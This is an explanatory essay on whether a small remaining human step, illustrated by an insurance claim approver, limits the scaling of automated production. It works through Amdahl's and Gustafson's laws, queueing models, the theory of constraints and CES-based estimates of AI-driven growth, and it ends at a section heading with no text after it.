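# Whether a small human input can limit the scaling of automated production

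## What it means for a small human input to limit a process

A human input is work in a process that people still do, including producing, checking, deciding on or approving something. As machines take over more work in offices, factories and laboratories, the human input shrinks, and people who study production disagree about how much the remaining human work can limit the whole process. Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when they began using computers to schedule large construction projects. Economists have recently returned to it because forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth depend heavily on the answer.

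An imaginary insurance firm needs 100 minutes of work to process each claim. Software spends 99 of them reading the form, checking the policy, comparing the bills with a price list and drafting a decision. A person spends the remaining minute reviewing and approving the draft, and the firm pays nothing until the person approves it. If the firm buys a thousand times as much computing power, whether it can handle a thousand times as many claims depends on several facts about the approver's minute, including some that matter more than its length.

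### Four measures of "small"

The human input in this firm is 1% of working time, but its share of cost may be different. If the approver earns $60 an hour and the software costs one cent a minute to run, the 99 minutes of computing cost 99 cents and the human minute costs a dollar, so people account for about half the cost of a claim. If the software needed hardware that cost a dollar a minute, the human minute would account for 1% of the cost.

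Counting people gives another answer. One approver can handle 480 claims in an eight-hour day, so a firm with 480 claims a day needs one approver and a firm with 480,000 needs a thousand, even though approval takes the same share of time and cost in both. The share of tasks depends on how the tasks are divided. Approval might be one task out of 20, or 5%, but counting reading the summary, weighing it and signing as separate tasks makes it three out of 22, or about 14%.

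The human input to an insurer's decisions can be very small. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in a 2023 ProPublica investigation that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. This is very little labor, whether measured in hours or people, but the denials depended on it because insurance rules required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds.

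Legislators can also change the size of such an input. Fox News reported in 2025 that Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a licensed physician to make an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment" before a denial, which would likely take longer than 1.2 seconds. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) forbids insurers to deny coverage for lack of medical necessity based solely on an AI system's output, without review by a clinician or another regulated professional. Both provisions concern denials. If an insurer lets software approve claims without human review and sends only the proposed denials to people, the human work grows with the number of denials, which may be a small fraction of all claims.

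Cost share, the measure economists tend to trust most, also does not settle whether a process can do without an input. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. A large cut in electricity would do far more damage than an equal cut at Walmart, because shoppers can go to other shops while most users of electricity have no substitute.

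### Four things an input can limit

The word "limits" is also ambiguous. The approver may limit how quickly the firm can finish one claim, how many claims it finishes per hour, the highest output it could ever reach, or how fast its output can grow in the long run.

The time one claim takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described a method developed with the chemical company DuPont for finding this chain in projects of up to 1,600 jobs. A delay in a job on the critical path delays the whole project by the same amount. Other jobs, which they called floaters, can run somewhat late without delaying it. In the claims firm, approval comes last and payment waits for it, so approval is on the critical path. Software a thousand times faster would cut 99 minutes to about six seconds,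 but a claim would still take over a minute because approval would be no faster (Amdahl's law is the general formula for this effect). Putting a second person on the same claim would hardly help. Kelley and Walker likewise assumed that extra workers or equipment can shorten a job only down to some minimum. Paying first and checking afterwards would help, because the check would no longer be on the critical path, though it would take just as much work.

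Throughput, the number of claims finished per unit of time, is instead limited by the bottleneck, the step with the least capacity. One approver can handle 60 claims an hour, and one copy of the software takes 99 minutes per claim. With fewer than 99 copies running, the software is the bottleneck and the approver is idle part of the time. With more than 99, the approver is the bottleneck and drafts pile up. The human share of the work on each claim is 1% in both cases. Given enough software, a second approver doubles throughput to 120 claims an hour but doesn't shorten the minute of approval that each claim needs. Conversely, a compulsory three-day waiting period would make every claim take longer but need not lower throughput, since any number of claims can wait at the same time.

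The ceiling on a process is the level its output approaches as the firm adds unlimited amounts of every input except the limited human one. If the law reserves approval to 1,000 licensed people and each claim takes one of them a minute, the ceiling is 60,000 claims an hour, however many computers the firm owns. If the firm can train more approvers as it needs them, the ceiling disappears, though approvers may still be the bottleneck on any given day.

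A small human input can also limit long-run growth without putting a ceiling on output. Suppose the number of licensed approvers rises by 1% a year and each claim always takes a minute to approve. Once the approvers are the bottleneck, the number of claims also grows by 1% a year, whatever happens to the software. At that rate, output would still eventually pass any number. A one-time improvement doesn't change the growth rate. If better screens cut approval to half a minute, output would double once and then go back to growing by 1% a year.

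### Complements, substitutes and essential work

Which of these limits applies depends largely on how easily something else can replace the scarce input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily one input or task replaces another when their relative prices change. Suppose approvers become 10% more expensive relative to computing. If the firm changes the ratio in which it uses them by less than 10%, the elasticity is below one and the inputs are complements. If it changes the ratio by more than 10%, they are substitutes. With complements, the input whose relative price rises takes up a growing share of spending, because the firm cannot cut back on it enough to offset the higher price.

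A single process can involve both complements and substitutes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which tasks are complements to one another, but a person and a machine are perfect substitutes within any single task. At the claims firm, form-reading and approval are complements because no amount of extra form-reading makes up for a missing approval. Within the approval task, the person and the machine are substitutes because a program that could approve claims reliably would completely replace the approver. Much of the disagreement about small human inputs comes from considering only one of these relations.

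In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a looser test that does not depend on a particular production function. He calls work "bottleneck" if output cannot grow without bound unless the quantity of that work also grows without bound or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Work is "supplementary" if output can keep growing while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. In factories, "bottleneck" ordinarily means whichever step is limiting output at the moment, so "essential" is a safer word for Restrepo's meaning. Under his test, an essential input does not necessarily cap output, which can keep rising with a fixed number of approvers as long as each further approval becomes worth more and more.

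Restrepo's examples of essential work include energy production, logistics and decision making, and his examples of supplementary work include customer support and judicial work. He offers these only as illustrations. An insurance approver does some work of both kinds, which suggests that the classification will be hard in practice.

### Per-unit and fixed human input

So far the approver has had to look at every claim. Suppose instead that the firm's staff spend 10,000 hours (600,000 minutes), once, writing a program that approves claims well enough to make the human minute unnecessary. After 600,000 claims, the two arrangements are the same on any measure based on time, since both have used one minute of human work per claim. The next 600,000 claims would take the approvers another 10,000 hours but require no more work from the programmers. At a billion claims, approval by hand would have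 taken nearly 17 million hours, or a year's work for more than 8,000 people, while the programmers' work would average a few hundredths of a second per claim.

Approving each claim is a per-unit human input, because the work must grow in proportion to output. Writing the program is a fixed human input, which the firm needs once however much it produces. Work done at a constant rate also counts as fixed, such as when a team of five revises the approval rules every month whether the firm has a thousand claims or a billion. The human share at one moment doesn't show whether the input is per-unit or fixed, and that difference matters more to whether the input limits the process than whether the share is 1% or 10%.

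Human input can be a small share of the work and still grow with output. If people approve only one claim in every hundred, the same staff can cover a hundred times more claims than if they approved every one, but their work still grows with output, so they reach the same limit at a higher volume. A monthly check of 1,000 randomly chosen claims stays the same size however many claims are produced, and it estimates the error rate among a billion claims about as well as among a million.

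A fixed input can still cause delay. The programmers' work is on the critical path of the changeover, because the firm has to keep approving claims by hand until they finish. The wait could be long if few people know how to write such a program. Whether an input is fixed also depends on the unit being counted. The program is a fixed input with respect to claims, but if the firm's growth came to depend on a steady stream of new programs, each taking 10,000 hours to write, this work would be a per-unit input with respect to programs.

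### The weakest link and the 1% input

One of two opposing intuitions about the approver's minute is that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In slides on the same subject, Jones cites the O-ring seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger and the supply chains that broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic. The labour economist David Autor wrote in 2015 that where several inputs are each essential, improving one does not remove the need for the others and almost always makes them more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a 2022 review of social-science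 research). On this view, more depends on the approver as the software gets faster.

Hulten's theorem supports the other intuition, that a 1% input is too small to matter much. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains the theorem, which holds that in a perfectly competitive economy a small change in one producer's efficiency changes total output by that change multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. The same arithmetic applies to the claims firm. If approvers account for 1% of costs and become 10% more productive, the cost of a claim falls by about 0.1%. Other details, such as how easily the firm could replace the approvers, don't affect the result.

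The theorem applies to small changes and becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. Baqaee's example is oil, whose sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 as supply tightened. A shock of the same size would therefore have done about four times as much damage in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the 1970s oil shocks reduced world output by 0.61% when this effect is included, compared with 0.23% when it is not. These figures give some support to both sides, because the simple calculation was too low by almost a factor of three, but the corrected loss was still under 1% even though oil is hard to replace.

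Those who think the 1% input unimportant also argue that everyone has a reason to get round an expensive obstacle. The firm can write a program to do the approving, check only a sample, or lobby for a change in the rules. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, puts growth at 30% a year or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Neither side has made an error of logic. The human input will limit production once volume grows far enough if every claim really must have its minute of human approval, but not if a program can do the approving.

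*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) suggests that growth may be held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The approver's minute can hold back the claims firm permanently only if three conditions all hold. First, the minute must be essential, so that no program, redesign or change in the law lets the firm pay claims without it. Second, the firm must need more of these minutes as its output grows, which is true of approving every claim but not of writing a program once. Third, the supply of approvals, which depends on the number of approvers and how fast each one works, must be unable to grow as fast as the rest of the firm could. A firm whose claims rise by 3% a year can probably hire enough approvers to keep up, but one whose claims could double every year would need about a thousand times as many approvals after ten years.

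## How one human step sets delay and throughput

The approver's minute limits how fast the insurer can finish a single claim even if the firm has no shortage of approvers. To see by how much, suppose a process takes one unit of time and people do a fraction h of it. Machines do the rest, 1 − h, and then become m times faster. The human part still takes h and the machine part now takes (1 − h)/m. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

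speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

This is Amdahl's law. For the insurance claim, h is 1%. Software 100 times faster cuts the total time from 100 minutes to 1.99, a speed-up of about 50. Software 1,000 times faster cuts it to 1.1 minutes, a speed-up of 91. As m grows without limit, the machine time approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h, which is 100. If people did 5% of the work, the limit would be 20.

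Making the software 100 times faster therefore achieves half of the greatest possible speed-up, and later improvements add much less. Once the software is 1,000 times faster, doubling its speed again saves three seconds per claim, while halving the minute the approver takes saves 30 seconds.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although his 1967 paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, contains no formula. In it, Amdahl argued against relying on many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which seemed to require sequential processing. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five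 to seven times the speed of a sequential one. In the modern formula, those limits correspond to sequential shares of 20% and 14%.

The same formula applies to AI systems that divide work among themselves. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how long teams of different numbers of AI agents took to finish a task. Extra agents gave almost no speed-up on tasks whose steps mostly had to be done in order. Even on highly parallel tasks, the teams' speed-up fell significantly short of Amdahl's limit. The formula gives a best case because it leaves out the time workers spend coordinating.

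### When the job grows instead

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three scientific programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. Sequential work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of these programs, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 times.

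Gustafson's explanation was that people with more processors run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before, rather than running the old problem faster. Loading the program and the other sequential parts take roughly the same time whatever the problem's size. Suppose that on N processors the sequential part takes a fraction s′ of the running time and the parallel part takes the rest, p′. A single processor would take s′ + p′N times as long to do the same job, so this is the speed-up, and it keeps growing as N grows.

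Gustafson's reply applies to a human step that takes no longer when the job gets bigger. Suppose an investigator at the insurer spends one minute describing a type of fraud, and one computer then spends 99 minutes searching old claims for it. With 1,000 computers, the whole job takes about 1.1 minutes, a speed-up of 91. But the investigator could also let the 1,000 computers run for the full 99 minutes and search 1,000 times as many claims. One computer would need just over 99,000 minutes to do that, so the speed-up is about 990. If the investigator has to read every suspicious claim the search turns up, the human work grows with the search and most of this gain disappears. The same is true of the approver, who spends a minute on each claim.

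Gustafson's reply also does not help someone waiting for one particular result. A customer with one claim does not get paid sooner just because the insurer can process more claims.

The two formulas are easy to misuse because Amdahl's h is the human share before the speed-up, while Gustafson's s′ is the share after it. Once the software is 100 times faster, the approver's minute takes up about half of the 1.99 minutes. Putting one-half into Amdahl's formula gives a limit of two, which is right for any further speed-up but leaves out the fiftyfold gain the firm has already made. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives a ten-processor example in which the same mistake produces a speed-up of 1.6 instead of the correct 4.6.

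### Human steps side by side and in sequence

Ten approvers can handle 600 claims an hour instead of 60, but hiring them leaves the time in Amdahl's formula unchanged.

When several people work on the same claim, the delay depends on whether they need each other's results. Suppose a disputed claim needs a minute each from a doctor, a lawyer and a fraud specialist. If all three can judge from the file alone, they can work at the same time and finish in one minute. If the lawyer needs the doctor's finding and the specialist needs the lawyer's opinion, the claim takes three minutes. Either way, the claim uses three minutes of human work. With one person in each role, the team can handle 60 claims an hour even in sequence, because the doctor can start the next claim while the lawyer reads this one.

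Hiring stops raising throughput when each piece of work depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a manager revises the approval rules, and each revision requires a day of thought about how the last one turned out. Ten managers working on the same rules cannot make ten such revisions in a day. (This kind of dependence also limits how far people can run AI research in parallel.)

Most large tasks contain some work of both kinds. Liang's preprint *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a task as a long series of decisions, some of which need human judgement. In this model, bigger teams finish sooner but spend more time coordinating. At best, a task four times as large takes about twice as long, while the total human effort still quadruples.

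### Waiting for the approver

The calculations so far assume that each claim arrives just when an approver is ready for it. In practice claims arrive unevenly, and some take longer to approve than others, so a queue forms.

The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It has one server, arrivals at random moments that do not depend on one another, and service times that vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If the server can handle μ claims an hour on average and λ claims an hour arrive, the mean time a claim spends waiting and being served is 1/(μ − λ) hours, a result that appears in the lecture notes of Virtamo, in *Queueing Theory*. For an approver who can handle 60 claims an hour, the model gives these figures:

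| Claims arriving per hour | Share of the approver's time in use | Mean number of claims waiting or under review | Mean time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 4 | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 | 20 minutes |
| 59.4 | 99% | 99 | 100 minutes |

Going from 30 claims an hour to 57 nearly doubles the approver's work but makes the average claim take ten times as long. At 59.4 claims an hour, the average claim spends 100 minutes with the approver, as long as the whole process took before the firm sped up its software.

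The delay appears before the approver reaches full capacity because the approver cannot save idle time for later. At 57 claims an hour, the approver is idle for an average of three minutes an hour. After a cluster of claims arrives, the approver handles 60 an hour while about 57 more come in, so the queue shrinks by only about three an hour. A backlog of 19 claims then takes over six hours to clear on average, and new clusters may arrive in the meantime. At 30 claims an hour, the same backlog takes 38 minutes. If claims arrived exactly evenly and each took exactly a minute, none would wait even at 59.4 an hour.

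Some claims take much longer than the mean. According to *The M/M/1 system*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, the chance that a claim takes more than k times the mean is e^(−k) if the approver handles claims in order of arrival. At 57 claims an hour, about one claim in seven takes more than 40 minutes and one in 20 takes more than an hour.

Real approval times probably vary less than in the model. If every approval took exactly a minute, the average wait before approval would be half as long, but it would still rise steeply near full capacity. Real arrivals may also bunch together more than in the model, for instance after a storm, which would make the waits longer.

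Having approvers share a queue can remove most of the wait before approval, though each approval still takes a minute. When a lone approver receives 54 claims an hour, each claim waits nine minutes on average. Ten approvers who share a single queue of 540 claims an hour are just as busy, but the average wait is about 40 seconds, because a claim waits only when all ten are occupied.

A firm that automates the other steps is likely to move down the table unintentionally, because faster software sends more drafts to the same approver, who may have seemed half idle before. Code review, where programmers check each other's changes before release, creates the same kind of queue.

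### Human hours as a + bQ

Adding approvers solves the queueing problem only for as long as the firm can keep adding them. To see how many it needs, let Q be the number of claims and write the human hours as

human hours = a + bQ

Here a is the fixed human input and b is the per-unit human input, in hours per claim. The average human time per claim is a/Q + b. As Q grows, a/Q shrinks towards zero and b stays the same.

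Suppose the firm has ten people who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 20,000 hours in total. If each claim takes a minute of their time, b is 1/60 of an hour, and they can approve at most 1.2 million claims a year. If they instead spend the first 10,000 hours on software that cuts the human time to an average of six seconds per claim, they approve nothing for half a year but can then approve up to 12 million claims a year.

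If the software took 20,000 hours to write, they would start half a year later and reach the same 12 million. If it cut the human time to three seconds, they could approve 24 million. The one-time work, a, changes when the firm can start, and b determines how far it can go with a given staff. Only b = 0 removes the ceiling. (If a includes recurring work, that work also uses up some of the staff's hours each year.)

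Liang argues that b is unlikely to reach zero in work that needs human judgement. In Liang's model, human effort consists of specifying what the AI should do, checking the result, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Each part grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows with the task. In simulated tasks where 30% of the decisions were novel, a more capable AI agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the task still roughly doubled the effort.

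The simulations could hardly have come out differently, because Liang builds this proportionality into the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges in the preprint. The result therefore depends on whether the assumptions hold, and Liang names several ways they could fail. Automatic tests could take over the checking. A single high-level instruction could settle many smaller decisions. An agent that learned during a task might need less and less guidance, so human effort could grow much more slowly than the task. This last possibility seems quite realistic for approving similar insurance claims.

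The size of b also depends on how carefully people check. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who sets up each project, hands it to an AI system and then reviews the result. The number of projects completed is the worker's available hours divided by the setup and review time per project. A better AI system makes shorter reviews worthwhile, but setup time limits output even with no review.

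Shorter reviews also let more errors through. When workers in this model overrate the AI, they can cut their reviews so much that a more capable system leads to fewer successful projects. The model assumes that a failed project earns the worker nothing but does no further damage, so firms whose mistakes are expensive probably need more checking than it predicts.

### Checking one claim in ten

The insurer could also keep each review at a full minute and review fewer claims. Suppose 2% of the software's drafts are wrong and the approver catches 90% of the errors in the claims they review. If the approver checks a random 10% of claims and the firm pays the rest immediately, one hour of the approver's time gives these results:

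| | Check every claim | Check 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong drafts | 1.2 | 12 |
| Errors caught | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Errors that pass | 0.12 | 10.92 |
| Errors that pass, as a share of claims | 0.2% | 1.82% |

The ceiling rises tenfold because b falls from 60 seconds to six. The approver reviews the same number of claims and catches the same number of errors as before, but 91 times as many errors pass, because the firm processes ten times as many claims and the error rate is about nine times higher. The firm would need software that makes about one-ninth as many mistakes per claim to get back to an error rate of 0.2% while checking only 10% of claims.

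At $60 an hour, checking 10% of claims instead of all of them saves 90 cents per claim but lets through 1.62 more errors per 100 claims. Leaving aside the value of handling more claims, the firm gains from this change if the average error costs it less than about $56.

The firm can catch more errors by choosing which claims to check. If the tenth of claims that the software selects contains half of the errors, the approver catches 5.4 errors an hour instead of 1.08, and 1.1% of claims go through with an error. Partial checking also shortens the queue. With 57 claims arriving an hour, only 5.7 go to the approver, and those take about 1.1 minutes on average instead of 20.

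Checking 10% of claims still leaves b above zero, whereas checking a fixed sample of 1,000 claims a month would move the checking from b to a. The fixed sample catches about 18 errors a month whatever the output, so if the firm handles a million claims, it misses almost all the errors. Its main use is to show the staff what the software gets wrong. If they then fix the program, the fix applies to every later claim.

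Liang is more doubtful, arguing that people need experience in proportion to the size of the task before they know how far to trust an AI system. That seems too strong when the task is to process many similar claims. With an error rate of 2%, the monthly sample of 1,000 will usually measure the rate to within about one percentage point, however many claims the firm handles. Liang's argument is more convincing when the cases keep changing, or when the errors that matter are too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000.

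### Speeding up the other steps

Firms often find it easier to buy faster software than to change the human step, but the theory of constraints, a management method from manufacturing, explains why faster software may achieve little. Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner (2007), in *The evolution of a management philosophy*, trace the theory to the late 1970s, when the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt wrote a scheduling program for a neighbour's chicken-coop factory and tripled its output. The theory's main principle is that at least one constraint limits what any system can achieve. Running the other steps at full capacity adds unfinished work but not output.

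In the claims firm, the stock is a pile of unapproved drafts. If the software produces 70 drafts an hour and the approver can handle 60, the firm approves 480 claims in an eight-hour day and has 80 drafts left over. If the firm doubles the speed of the software, it still approves 480 claims and has 640 drafts left over, nearly 11 hours of work for the approver.

Goldratt's method has five steps. The firm finds the constraint, gets as much as possible out of it, paces everything else to match it, adds capacity there if it needs more output, and starts again once the constraint has moved. The insurer might begin by making sure the approver never has to search for a missing document, which costs less than hiring. It would then let the software draft claims only slightly ahead of the approver. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Goldratt (2006) credits Henry Ford with an early version of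 this pacing. Ford limited the space for parts between work stations, so workers had to stop when it was full.

Pacing means leaving people or machines idle, which many managers dislike. Watson and colleagues describe how workers in some factories ignored Goldratt's schedules and made parts nobody needed yet, because their employers judged them on how busy they were.

Watson and colleagues report that, in formal tests, factories using the method produced more while holding less stock. They also report that fewer than 5% of American manufacturing plants relied on it to guide improvements in 2003. Balakrishnan, Cheng and Trietsch (2008), in *The Theory of Constraints in Academia*, describe a continuing debate about how much of the method is new and how well it works. Whatever the outcome of that debate, a chain of steps cannot finish units faster than its slowest step can handle them.

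Goldratt's slogan that "an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is a mirage", which appears in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, is true of throughput but not always of delay. Suppose the approver is the bottleneck and the software's time to draft a claim falls from 99 minutes to 50. The firm finishes no more claims per hour, but each customer gets an answer 49 minutes sooner, provided the firm does not let the software start more claims and lengthen the queue for approval.

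The MIT slides also show that once one bottleneck is relieved, another step can limit output. In their example, a production line has three departments that can handle 100, 75 and 110 units a week, and the firm earns $100 on each unit. For $100,000, the middle department can add capacity for 25 units a week and save $20,000 a year in labour. Its manager counts only the labour savings and expects to recover the money in five years. The whole firm recovers it in eight or nine months because it sells 25 more units a week. Spending another $100,000 on the middle department alone would add no output, because the first department can handle only 100 units a week.

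A constraint can also lie outside the process. Suppose the insurer's software can draft 200 claims an hour and its customers submit 90. A second approver doubles approval capacity from 60 claims an hour to 120, but output rises only to 90. A third would shorten the queue but add no output, because the firm would already be handling every claim submitted.

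## How output depends on the scarcest task

The queue for the approver forms because every claim needs exactly one approval. Economists say that such a process has fixed proportions, and its output is the minimum of its inputs:

claims paid = min(drafts, approvals)

Most production is less rigid than this. If the insurer uses more computing on each draft to add a clearer summary and links to the evidence, the approver might need 40 seconds instead of 60. The extra software work then makes up for some of the missing human work, though probably not all. To calculate how much a scarce task limits output, economists need a formula that allows for different degrees of substitution between tasks.

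### The CES function

The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function, which Jones and Tonetti apply to tasks. With two tasks it is

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to one and reflect how important each task is. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for complements and above one for substitutes. It is the same whatever the mix of tasks, which is why the function has "constant" in its name. More tasks simply make the sum longer. (Jones and Tonetti use a continuous range of tasks and multiply the result by a term for other sources of productivity, but neither changes the argument here.)

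When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Suppose drafting and approval have equal weights and σ is 0.5, so that ρ is −1. The function becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/drafting + 0.5/approval)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. Ten units of drafting raise it to 1.82, and a thousand raise it to 1.998. More drafting shrinks the first term of the sum, but the second term stays at 0.5, so output cannot reach 2 without more approval.

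When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, so the drafting term grows as drafting increases instead of shrinking. A hundred units of drafting and one of approval then give an output of about 30, and more drafting can raise output without limit. As σ falls towards zero, the CES function approaches the minimum of the two inputs, at which point extra drafting adds nothing.

### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti use this function to ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some of the tasks. The answer depends only on σ and those tasks' current share of total cost.

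The derivation starts from prices. In a competitive market, a unit of a task earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For a CES function, this means that task 1's share of total cost is α₁(Y₁/Y)^ρ, and the shares of all the tasks add up to one. Let s be the combined cost share of the tasks that machines take over, so that the rest have a share of 1 − s. As machines become infinitely productive at the first group, its term in the sum falls to zero, because ρ is negative. The other tasks' term stays the same if people and machines do the same amount of them as before. Dividing new output by old output therefore gives

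(new Y / old Y)^ρ = 1 − s

and solving for the ratio gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If machines did all the software industry's work, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by 0.9% according to the formula with σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value. The rise would be 2% with σ at 0.5 and 6% with σ at 0.75.

Their second example covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. They put the gain in output at 18% with σ at 0.3, although the formula gives about 19%. The gain is 50% with σ at 0.5, and output more than triples with σ at 0.75.

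These gains are surprisingly small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, and they depend on σ being below one. If σ is exactly one, the formula gives an infinite gain, because no task is then essential. A modeller who chooses that value for convenience therefore assumes the answer. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) points out that one well-known model of explosive growth from AI research makes this choice, which removes bottlenecks "by construction".

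Besides a constant σ, the derivation assumes competitive prices and a fixed list of tasks. If approvers can charge more than an extra approval is worth, perhaps because the law limits their number, their cost share overstates how much output depends on them. As for the fixed list, Jones and Tonetti note that inventing a new task could easily lower output in a model like theirs, since each new task is one more thing that has to go right. They instead treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling the soil with a tractor rather than an ox.

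The cost share also has to be measured before the change. Once machines do their tasks for free, people receive all the income, and anyone measuring shares then would wrongly conclude that machines had contributed nothing. The same mistake is possible with the human share in Amdahl's law.

### A 1% human remainder

If machines do tasks that make up 99% of costs, 1/(1 − s) is 100. Infinite productivity in those tasks then multiplies output by about 7 if σ is 0.3, by 100 if σ is 0.5 and by a million if σ is 0.75. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), output would not rise at all. Whether a 1% human input matters therefore depends mostly on σ, and the next section covers the evidence on its size.

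Infinite productivity is a strange thing to assume, however, and it exaggerates the differences between these cases. If machines become m times as productive and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1 − s + s·m^ρ)^(1/ρ). With people at 1% of costs, this gives:

| Machines become | Output multiplies by, at σ = 0.3 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as productive | 6.1 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
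| 1,000 times as productive | 7.2 | 91 | 772 |
| 1,000,000 times as productive | 7.2 | 100 | 127,000 |
| infinitely productive | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

When machines improve tenfold, output rises at least sixfold in all three columns, so σ makes fairly little difference, but it matters much more when they improve a thousandfold. The million in the last column is very remote, because machines would need to become about 55 million times as productive to reach even half of it.

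The middle column repeats the figures from Amdahl's law because, when σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/m), which is Amdahl's formula with cost shares in place of time shares. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to a firm's costs is therefore implicitly assuming that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

In the table, people account for 1% of costs, not 1% of time. In the claims firm with cheap software, approval is about half the cost, so making the software free would multiply output by only 1.3 if σ is 0.3, or by 2 if σ is 0.5. If computing cost a dollar a minute, as the approver does, the table's 1% figures would apply, and improving the software could raise output much more.

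### Moving people to the tasks that remain

In the analysis so far, people stop working when machines take over their jobs. In practice, many of them would find other work, and some could do the tasks that machines cannot. Accounting for this changes the results a great deal.

Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy, with equal numbers of equally productive workers on each, and machines then become infinitely productive at 95% of the tasks. Each task had the same cost before automation, so s is 0.95 and 1/(1 − s) is 20. If σ is 0.3, and the number of workers on the remaining tasks and their productivity stay the same, output rises to 20^(3/7), or about 3.6, times its original level.

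If everybody moves to the remaining 5% of tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers. People now produce 20 times as much of everything that limits output, so output rises by another factor of 20, to about 72 times its original level. In general, when machines take over a fraction β of the tasks, the gain without movement is (1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Moving the workers multiplies this by 1/(1 − β), which gives

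(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

Moving workers to the remaining task can raise output greatly even with fixed proportions. If 20 clerks each do one step of every claim and software takes over every step except approval, output stays the same as long as one clerk approves claims and the other 19 sit idle. If all 20 approve claims, the office can pay 20 times as many. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a process that is 5% human, because it assumes that time saved on one step can be used for the next.

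Jones and Tonetti use the expression without movement for the gain from infinitely automating 95% of tasks, and the one with movement, in an earlier section, for how automation raises the productivity of labour. The smaller figure is right if machines already did 95% of the tasks, because improving the machines frees no workers, and the larger figure is right if people did all the tasks before.

Today's economy is somewhere between the two. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023 and that capital received 42% of the income. Suppose that machines then became infinitely productive at all but 5% of tasks, and that workers were equally productive at every task. The people who had been doing 19% of the tasks would all move to the remaining 5%, so each of those tasks would have 3.8 times as many workers. With σ at 0.3, output would rise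 about 2.2 times if workers didn't move and about 8.5 times if they did. The 81% is a rough figure because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT to judge long lists of tasks.

The larger gain also requires that the workers who move are good at their new jobs. In the example with all tasks done by people, if the newcomers are half as productive as existing workers, output rises about 38-fold instead of 72-fold. If the remaining task requires a medical licence that none of the newcomers has, output rises 3.6-fold. In Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19% if all the programmers and accountants became equally good electricians and carers, doubling the labour in non-cognitive tasks. Retraining takes years, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to the short run and the larger one to the long run.

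### When one bad step spoils the product

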